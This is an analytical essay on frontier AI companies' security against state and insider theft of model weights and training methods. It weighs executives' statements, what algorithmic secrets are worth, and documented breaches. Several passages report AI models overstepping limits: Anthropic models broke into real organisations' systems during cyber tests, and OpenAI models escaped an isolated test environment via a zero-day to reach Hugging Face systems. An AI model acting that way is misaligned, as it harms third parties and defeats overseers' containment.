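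The argument resurfaced in July 2026, when Chinese open models were catching up with American ones and American officials were considering restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) included Sacks among critics who feared that safety rules for open models would entrench the largest companies. Axios agreed that companies with closed models stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones.

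Supporters of open models also worried that if government officials came to regard distillation as theft, they might in effect restrict open models that had nothing to do with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, feared that researchers would lose models they could modify and study freely. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework that could evaluate new models quickly.

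Huang then led the open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter, since export controls cost it sales in China and anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although they sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier developer that refused, which left it alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. If commercial interest alone decided these positions, the three companies should have taken the same one. However, signing did not oblige OpenAI or Google to publish anything, so supporting openness required fairly little of them.

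Amodei answered the accusations in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also argued that a ban would not make anyone safer, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States had, whether or not it published them. The most dangerous model, in his view, might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services.

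He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but he rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

Amodei admitted that a ban would help Anthropic but opposed it anyway, which came close to a statement against interest. He gave up little, though, because much of the industry was already campaigning against a ban. His position also wasn't new. Early in 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that whether a model's weights were open was "mostly" a red herring, and that Anthropic's main competitors were the companies with strong models.

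Critics could point to Anthropic's March 2025 submission, which recommends "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". If those restrictions had covered published weights, they would have come close to a ban on openly releasing some American models, because a developer can't put a file on the open internet and keep it out of China. Anthropic didn't specify which weights it meant. The federal rule then in force, which Anthropic wanted to tighten, exempted published weights.

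The measures Amodei does support would still help his company. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation would protect its product. He says safeguards are very difficult to apply to open models, so mandatory tests might be harder for those models to pass. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that limits on access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

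One way to test a charge of regulatory capture is to see whether a company asks for rules that would bind it too. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of an AI safety bill that would have made developers undergo independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue those that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic would have had to obey the stricter rules itself, though a large company can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can.

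Zuckerberg has faced the same accusation. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg about the importance of open AI, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems Meta designed. Zuckerberg's defence of distillation also suits Meta, which has struggled to keep up with the companies whose models a distiller would most want to copy.

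### What a motive can prove

A motive gives listeners a reason to discount a statement, but it does not make the statement false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener sees a 50 per cent chance that a company is too weak to stop an attack by a state, and thinks a weak company would admit it 60 per cent of the time. If a well-defended company would falsely claim to be weak only 5 per cent of the time, an admission should raise the listener's estimate that the company is weak from 50 to about 92 per cent. If the benefits of looking weak are so great that a well-defended company would make the claim 40 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent, but the admission is still slight evidence that the company is weak.

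Some of that evidence comes from people who don't sell AI models. In 2024, RAND reached similar conclusions about top-priority state operations, though it drew partly on interviews with company staff. Neuberger, who blames the companies for doing too little, also believes they are vulnerable. Zuckerberg's agreement is weaker evidence, because in 2024 he too stood to gain from the claim that theft was easy.

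The timing also makes it less likely that Amodei invented the weakness to win favours. He told Patel in August 2023 that a determined state would succeed in stealing Claude 2, and asked for no help in that interview. That was 19 months before he took his requests to the White House and almost three years before the row over open models. But he may have foreseen some of the benefits of admitting the weakness. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and he had urged senators to secure the AI supply chain a month before he spoke to Patel.

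Actions that require a sacrifice are more persuasive than early statements. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman said a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing. Amodei replied that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe, and had arguably given up the chance to launch before ChatGPT. That delay is fair evidence that Anthropic takes some dangers seriously, but it had nothing to do with protecting model weights.

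Self-interest probably affects which true things executives say more than it leads them to invent things. Amodei can speak more comfortably at a foreign-policy meeting about Chinese spies, which supports a request for help, than about an unpatched server, which would only embarrass him. The statements that deserve the most trust are therefore those that reflect badly on the speaker's own company and come with no request. Amodei's answer to Patel is one. Another is the February 2026 Risk Report's statement that Anthropic's defences fall short, although it also helps justify the company's narrower commitments. The $100 million figure deserves less trust because it makes the company's secrets sound valuable and came with a request for help.

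## Whether a few lines of code can be worth $100 million

Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets" in March 2025 but did not say what the figure measured. The easiest interpretation to check is the value of the computing a secret saves, because that depends only on the cost of training a model and how much the secret reduces it.

Amodei had described the second number two months earlier in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A method with a compute multiplier of 2 lets a company train a model for $5 million that would otherwise have cost $10 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute-saving methods. Many have a multiplier of about 1.2, some have about 2, and occasionally one has about 10.

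### The saving on one training run

A small, ordinary improvement can be worth $100 million if the training run is large enough. If a run used to cost C, a method with multiplier m cuts the cost to C/m and saves C − C/m. With a multiplier of 1.25, a $500 million run costs $400 million, which saves $100 million. With a multiplier of 1.2, a $1 billion run costs about $833 million, which saves about $167 million.

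In the same essay, Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, at a few tens of millions of dollars. No method could have saved $100 million on training that model alone, so if he meant computing costs, he must have been thinking of larger runs or several models together.

Training runs have grown since, but estimates of their cost vary widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, puts the cost of training programmes for 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, uses a figure of roughly $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026.

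Anthropic's own figures suggest a lower number. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion of the disclosure, pointed out that the largest models may have used more.

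Those 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. This estimate assumes a chip that costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. At that speed, the operations take about 69 million chip-hours.

| Multiplier | How often companies find one, according to Amodei | Saving on a $140 million run | Saving on a $500 million run | Saving on a $1.5 billion run |
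|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Frequently | $23 million | $83 million | $250 million |
| 2 | Sometimes | $70 million | $250 million | $750 million |
| 10 | Very rarely | $126 million | $450 million | $1.35 billion |

So a typical small method would save much less than $100 million per run on most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Saving $100 million on a $140 million run would take a multiplier of about 3.5.

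But the final run is only part of what a company spends on computing. Amodei wrote that AI companies have many more chips than they use for their headline models, and that the rest go to research and to training models that are not yet ready. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that the final run for Moshi, a speech model, took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the computing, depending on the component and the stage of training. If a $140 million run were a tenth of the total, a 1.2 multiplier that helped with all of the work would save about $230 million. That is an upper limit, because many experiments test things that the method doesn't speed up. A small speech project may also be a poor guide to Anthropic's budget.

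Amodei argued that companies spend the savings on smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much. A company that keeps its budget at C and adopts the method gets a model that would previously have cost m times C, so the method could instead be valued at C(m − 1). On a $140 million run, a multiplier of about 1.7 would make the method worth $100 million. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the company would have paid the higher price.

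The values of separate secrets shouldn't be added together. Ten methods with a multiplier of 1.2 would each save $167 million on a $1 billion run, but together they can't save $1.67 billion. If their effects multiply, the total multiplier is 1.2 to the power of 10, or about 6.2, which saves about $840 million. In practice the saving would probably be smaller. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements on small language models, separately and together. The product of the separate gains was a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the measured improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold.

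### A secret worth $100 million that fits in a sentence

The best public example of a short and valuable method is how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. In a 2020 paper, Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI recommended spending most of any budget increase on a bigger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the model and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it.

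The new rule is one line of arithmetic, and DeepMind published it, so anyone could use it for free. A LessWrong essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes the old rule as the only exception to the field's habit of keeping such settings roughly optimal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 computing budgets, which would save about $102 million on a $140 million run. They warn that nobody knows how many developers had followed the old rule. Still, the example shows that Amodei's description can be literally true.

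Other valuable knowledge is much bulkier. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while changes to the models made it less than four times more efficient. A company can describe a way of filtering web pages in a few lines, but the resulting dataset is large, so copying it would be more like stealing weights.

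These experiments may understate what model changes are worth to a frontier company. Patel and Han think such changes were valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, by stopping them from crashing or running out of memory. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

### How far ahead a secret puts its owner

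Because training methods keep improving, one can also measure a secret by how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If the computing needed for a given model falls g-fold a year, it falls by a factor of g^t over t years. Setting g^t equal to the secret's gain, m, gives t = ln m / ln g.

Amodei guessed in early 2025 that g was about 4, up from the 1.68 his team published in 2020. At that rate, a 1.2 multiplier is worth 0.13 years, or about seven weeks.

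A more recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. They estimated the slope of that line from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They credited better methods and data with any improvement that the extra computation did not explain.

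Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, which reduces the seven weeks to about five. This estimate is very uncertain, because the rates for the three families were about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A rate of 1 means no progress, so a rival would never catch up unless it found the method itself. At a rate of 50, a rival would make up a 1.2 multiplier in less than three weeks.

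The pace has probably not slowed since. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year in OpenAI's published results on how well its models predict text. Those results reflect both better methods and more chips, so they don't give a new value for g.

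Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside companies. He suspects that companies get such figures by asking how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's larger model. In his invented example, this approach gives about a threefold gain, but comparing the old and new methods at last year's smaller scale gives only a 2.5-fold gain.

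A thief who is behind the leaders may be improving faster than they are. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Multiplier | Progress of 4x a year | Progress of 6x a year | Catching up at 20x a year |
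|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |

These times show how far ahead the method's owner is, but the lead can last longer. If the owner and a rival improve at the same speed, a 1.2 multiplier keeps the owner seven weeks ahead until the rival learns the method or something better replaces it.

Stealing one small secret would therefore do little to reduce the two-year lead that Amodei hopes to protect, but stealing a whole collection could erase much of that lead. The ten methods above, with a joint multiplier of 6.2, are equivalent to almost 16 months of progress at a fourfold annual rate, or about 11 months if they overlap as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

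### Why the same secret is worth more to a bigger company

Some methods give a larger multiplier the more computation a company uses. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the network design it replaced grew from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They estimate that it reached several hundredfold at 2023 computing budgets, though this extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave the same benefit at every scale, usually less than twofold.

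A method like this saves more for a buyer with a large cluster, because both C and m are bigger. In an example with made-up figures, Davidson supposes that a method has a multiplier of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A university spending $5,000 on the small run would save about $450, while a company spending $500 million on the large one would save $375 million.

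Chip export controls therefore make stolen methods less valuable to Chinese developers, at least where the methods depend on scale, because developers without enough chips can't make full use of them. This weakens Amodei's argument about the value of the secrets but supports his call for chip controls.

Scale also makes some methods expensive to discover. A method may look useless, or even harmful, in a small test, so a researcher has to risk a lot of computing to find out that it works. A thief who learns the result avoids both that expense and the failed attempts. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, but Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the US House science committee, noted that this figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments. The formula C(1 − 1/m) also leaves out such costs.

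### Guarding a kilobyte

Limiting the speed of outgoing data doesn't protect a method this short. At a speed that would make a terabyte of weights take eleven days to send, a kilobyte takes a thousandth of a second. A limit low enough to stop the kilobyte would also stop staff from sending email.

Staff who change jobs also take what they remember with them. Prosecutors can show that someone downloaded files, but they will find it much harder to show that an idea came from memory. Anthropic tells people about a method only if they need it, which reduces the number who could leak it. But methods interact, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so somebody has to know several of them to find out which work well together.

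A competitor can sometimes benefit from learning that a method worked, without learning the method itself. If the method helps only at great scale, the competitor then knows where to use its own computing power. Companies treat such results as sensitive. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

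OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated before he published the record of how well OpenAI's models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published it anyway, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Both companies evidently decided that the benefit was worth some loss of secrecy. Their caution is good evidence that they consider research results valuable, but it doesn't show how valuable.

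### Rediscovery, publication and skill

The main objection to the $100 million figure is that a rival may soon find the method without stealing it. Amodei himself expected American companies to match DeepSeek's savings "because they too are achieving the usual trend in cost reduction", rather than by copying DeepSeek.

Reasoning models show how quickly this can happen. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It kept the method secret and showed users only the final answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei judged to be essentially a replication of o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. At fourfold progress a year, a tenfold advantage should last about 20 months, but DeepSeek released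 R1 after about four.

Amodei said several companies could catch up at once because the technique was new, so even a little spending produced large gains. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models, so the four months may reflect distillation as well as independent rediscovery.

A stolen secret saves money only if the thief would not have found it independently before the next big run. Suppose a rival is about to spend $1 billion on training and has an even chance of discovering a 1.2 multiplier in time. The expected saving from stealing it falls from $167 million to about $83 million. If the rival has already begun the run and can't change the method halfway, the secret saves nothing until the next run.

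Chinese companies also give away many of their methods. Amodei praised DeepSeek's innovations in V3, including a better way to manage the model's working memory and an advance in "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. He expected both American and Chinese developers to adopt them. By early 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most of the leading open reasoning models came from Chinese institutions.

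Anyone content to be somewhat behind the frontier has less and less reason to steal secrets. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* forecasts that the cost of matching the previous frontier, starting from an open model, will fall from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions. Secrets are mainly valuable to the few developers trying to reach the frontier.

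Such a developer still needs the computing power and skill to make the method work on its own machines. Amodei made a similar point to ChinaTalk about building on stolen weights. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. In that model, a team with as much talent as Anthropic's but a tenth of its research computing makes progress about 35 per cent as fast. Stolen ideas would spare the team some experiments, but it would still have to test the ideas and adapt them.

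### The saving is not the damage

Unlike a bank robbed of $100 million, a company whose training method is stolen still has what was taken, and its next model costs no more to train than before. The company loses its exclusive use of the method, and any customers who leave because the theft made a rival's model better or cheaper.

The owner's loss could be much smaller than the thief's saving, and may be almost nothing if the thief sells only in countries where the owner has no customers. It could also be much larger, since a company that keeps its lead for two extra months may win contracts worth far more than the computing it saved. To the public, a method that saves a hostile government $100 million matters little if the government could easily have paid, but a great deal if it has run out of chips and could not otherwise have trained a dangerous model.

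The saving is a better guide to whether the method is worth stealing. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state's hackers costs up to $10 million. A 1.2 multiplier saves $83 million on a $500 million training run. If the state's developers could use the method in such a run and had no other way to get it in time, a 12 per cent chance of success would be enough for the operation to pay for itself on average. A criminal gang could make the same calculation, but it would first have to find a buyer with $500 million to spend on training.

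## Whether break-ins and outside reviews bear the statements out

Most of what the public has heard about the chance of a successful break-in came from the companies themselves. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews, a less self-interested source, had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify the story, according to its report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

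Brianna Rosen, the former White House security official who has studied both companies, gave much the same judgement under her own name. Mehta reports that she told the Financial Times the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it takes to stop a state like China. She added that people had been warning about this for years.

Anthropic objected to the newspaper's description of the reviews. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

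### What a review from outside can show

A reviewer without access can still learn a lot from published policies, former employees and the internet-facing parts of a network. These sources are most useful for finding gaps. If several engineers say they keep weights on their laptops, the company is not at SL3, whatever else it does. Confirming from outside that a defence works is much harder. For example, a rule that two people must approve every request may have exceptions that nobody mentions.

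A reviewer can therefore rate a company too low by not knowing about a secret safeguard, or too high by missing a flaw. Anthropic's objection is a reason to trust the rating less, but not to think the true level is higher. Even a perfect rating would show only which attackers the defences should stop, not whether someone had already got in.

The objection matters less because the rating is consistent with Anthropic's own documents. RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders, but Anthropic does not promise to stop sophisticated ones. The company was already claiming slightly less than SL3, so a careful reader of its policy could have guessed the rating.

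The reviews provide more new information about OpenAI, which has not published a list of attackers it can't stop. OpenAI's rating relies on two unnamed people and Rosen. A company that falls short of SL3 also misses the two levels meant to stop state attackers, so if the rating is right, OpenAI has the same weakness that Anthropic admits to.

Earlier outside assessments were also critical. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had found pitiful protection against espionage at some of the leading companies. Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These opinions agree, but they shouldn't count as three separate measurements, because few people know how these companies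 protect their models and the assessments probably share sources.

Anthropic could answer its own objection by giving security reviewers access to its systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 the company gave researchers from the evaluator METR employee-level access to its internal systems. METR's work concerns model safety rather than defence against theft, but a security team could use a similar arrangement.

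### Friendly hackers and a hostile state

A break-in is stronger evidence than a rating. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that people in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use. They got in through flaws in other firms' software. Mowshowitz called it the scariest hack of a bad month and noted that OpenAI relies on Slack too.

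Employees discuss training methods on a company's chat service, and some valuable methods fit in a message, though the company keeps its weights elsewhere. If friendly hackers could read those messages, a state intelligence service with a stock of zero-days very likely could too. Neither break-in shows how hard it would be to reach the weights from there.

On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. American officials said the hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can move quickly from one target to the next. Reuters could not verify this report either. If the report is right, Amodei's statement that a determined state "would succeed" against Anthropic looks unsurprising, since even agencies with decades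 of experience of foreign spies failed to keep the hackers out. The comparison is rough, because a government agency has to defend a huge number of systems, many of them old, while a company can concentrate on a few servers.

### What people have taken

The best-known cases at frontier AI companies differ a lot in what the company lost.

| Company and date | What they took | Who took it | How it came out |
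|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of AI designs, from a staff forum | A hacker, apparently acting alone | The New York Times, July 2024 |
| Google, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and computing systems | Linwei Ding, an engineer | US prosecutors, March 2024 |
| xAI, July 2025 | Confidential files, according to xAI | Xuechen Li, an engineer | xAI's lawsuit, August 2025 |
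| Anthropic, early 2026 | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and other models | Contractors at data-labelling firms | An outside tip, then Anthropic's August risk report |

A hacker who broke into OpenAI read an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the break-in in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, afterwards wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

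Linwei Ding took information from Google without hacking. From May 2022 he copied text from Google's internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software that make up Google's AI supercomputers. They contained no model weights and little about training methods. Meanwhile he was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese company and founding another.

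Google noticed only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A few weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

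In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities. Of the four cases, this is the closest to theft by a state, but Ding seems to have offered his services to the government rather than acted on its orders.

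xAI's case against Xuechen Li is weaker evidence, because it consists largely of one side's allegations. The company said that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and that he later admitted taking files and trying to cover his tracks. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI as well, which replied that it had no interest in other companies' secrets.

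The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's account of a breach by contractors. A few people at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and then used models they weren't authorised to use. This access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the core network.

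Anthropic could end the contractors' access in an afternoon, which it could not have done to someone with a copy of the model's weights. But for two weeks the contractors had a very capable model without its biological filters, which is one thing a weight thief would want. The contractors also worked for other firms, which supports Habryka's complaint that Anthropic's security depends on people it does not employ.

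A spy can also get valuable information without touching a computer. An OpenAI meeting room was reportedly bugged, for instance. A listening device is a cheap way to collect secrets that can be told in a sentence, but the report alone doesn't establish that OpenAI lost anything.

### The missing case

None of these people took the weights of a frontier model. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing weights from any company. Meta's Llama did leak in 2023, and a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said it was an old model leaked by a customer's employee. Both leaks became public because someone posted the files for anyone to download, which a spy service would have no reason to do.

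The lack of public reports of stolen weights is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights in the past three years. If such a theft would have become public with probability d, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 0.3(1 − d)/(1 − 0.3d). If d is 80 per cent, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent, but if d is 20 per cent, it falls only to about 26 per cent.

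Several recent cases suggest that d is low. Evidence of Ding's uploads lay in Google's own records for more than a year, although Google had one of the most experienced security teams in the industry. Anthropic provided another example by accident when its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, which it disclosed in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords.

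In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its own search had missed. That search had covered about 141,000 test transcripts with the help of an AI agent, but had overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

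That result is fairly reassuring about the models' behaviour, but a foreign intruder would be harder to detect. Anthropic had transcripts of what its models had done. A security team looking for an intruder has to rely on logs, which a skilled intruder may have altered, and it may not know where to look.

Companies sometimes discover a theft through the thief's own product. In 2011, the American firm AMSC learned that the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel had stolen its control software when engineers found the software running in a Sinovel turbine. A company might similarly recognise its stolen AI model if the thief offered it to the public. Theft of a training method would be much harder to detect, because a rival that suddenly improves may have discovered the method independently.

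One piece of evidence points the other way. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fake accounts. They would have had little reason to do this if they already had Claude's weights, since they could have run a stolen copy as often as their chips allowed. So they probably did not have the weights. But a spy service might steal a model for its own use and never share it with a commercial company.

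### Insiders and zero-days

Three of the four cases involve people with some legitimate access, while the companies' admissions focus on states with zero-days. Insiders may be the more common thieves, but they are also much easier to catch and name. An engineer who joins a rival after a theft has left traces under his own account, and his employer can sue him. A company that finds signs of a foreign intruder may never learn who it was, and would have little to gain from announcing the break-in. So the public cases can't show how common each kind of theft is.

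The cases do support the part of Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders, which gets less attention in speeches. Ding needed only an ordinary laptop and a personal account to copy Google's files. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped promising to guard against the sort of engineer who would do the same with model weights.

The use of a zero-day may soon stop being a sign that a state is behind an attack. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day and then reached Hugging Face's working systems. If a model can find a zero-day during a test, a criminal gang with a good enough model may no longer need to buy one.

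### Who spoke first

Amodei made his general admission to Patel in August 2023, before the public knew of any of the four cases. He could have based his March 2025 remark that thieves "may be succeeding" on public information alone, since American prosecutors had charged Ding a year earlier and the New York Times had already reported the OpenAI intrusion.

Companies have been less forthcoming about particular incidents. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for about 15 months, until the newspaper reported it. In October 2023, half a year after telling its staff about the intrusion, it publicly described its investment in cybersecurity without mentioning the hacker. That statement was about protecting weights, which the hacker had not reached, but the incident would have helped readers judge it. Google took Ding's case to the authorities fairly quickly, and the public learned of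 it from the indictment. Anthropic found out about its contractors from an outsider in April 2026 and gave its account in August. Only xAI announced its loss within weeks, while asking a court for help.

Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they exclude anything a company discovered and kept quiet. Anthropic's recent record is better than these examples alone suggest. Mowshowitz wrote that its August report disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He made this conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

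The law does not always require companies to report a theft. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but under its 2025 statute the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model and used it secretly for research might never cause such harm. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition for federal law, which would include any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights.

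## What a government could add, and what it has added so far

When company heads ask for government help, they can mean classified warnings, vetting of staff, security tests by government hackers, standards for hardware and buildings, prosecution, money, or rules that bind every company at once. A company could do some of these things itself. Thiergart told a conference in May 2025 that SL5 would need industry and government to work together, "unlike security level four and below". If she is right, a lack of government help explains why no company has reached SL5, but it doesn't explain why so few have reached SL4.

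### What a company can't do alone

A company's security staff can study attacks on their own network and buy reports from security firms. An intelligence agency can also intercept the attackers' communications, which no company may lawfully do, so it may learn that a foreign service has picked a target before the break-in begins. Passing the warning to the company is harder, because the most useful details often reveal how the agency learned them, and only people with security clearances may read them. The agency can write a version without those details, but then the company has less information for judging the warning.

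Companies can check an applicant's references, but they can't search intelligence files for the applicant's foreign contacts, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that the government could use its expertise to screen the companies' staff and catch spies among them. The screening would have to continue after hiring. Linwei Ding, for example, had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its files.

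Ladish also thinks that governments employ the best attackers, while many of the best defenders work for technology companies, so a friendly state's hackers could test a company more realistically than hired testers can. But if a government agency uses a zero-day in such a test, the company may notice it, and the agency can't use it again once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. If the agency holds back its best tools, a company that passes the test still can't be sure of its defences.

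Industry has started work on standards for hardware and buildings without waiting for the government. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, with Phil Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology. The group had about 40 people in May 2025. It aimed to give American companies, within three years, the option of SL5, the level meant to protect weights from a top-priority state operation. Thiergart thought the work needed to be done in one or two years and had started about three years late.

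She doubted that companies could simply copy how the government protects its own secrets. They don't have time to move their whole supply chain to the United States, and few engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. Strict rules about who may know what, as in classified programmes, would slow research too much. The task force had not yet established whether a company could still serve customers at SL5. If it can't, SL5 will suit only models that a company uses internally.

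The government can contribute its knowledge of physical spying and, eventually, armed force. Ladish said that "you need people with guns", because good network security is useless if someone can walk in and take the hard drives. A company can hire armed guards, as American nuclear power stations do. But private guards could not stop a host government from seizing a data centre abroad, one of the thefts Amodei warned about in 2025.

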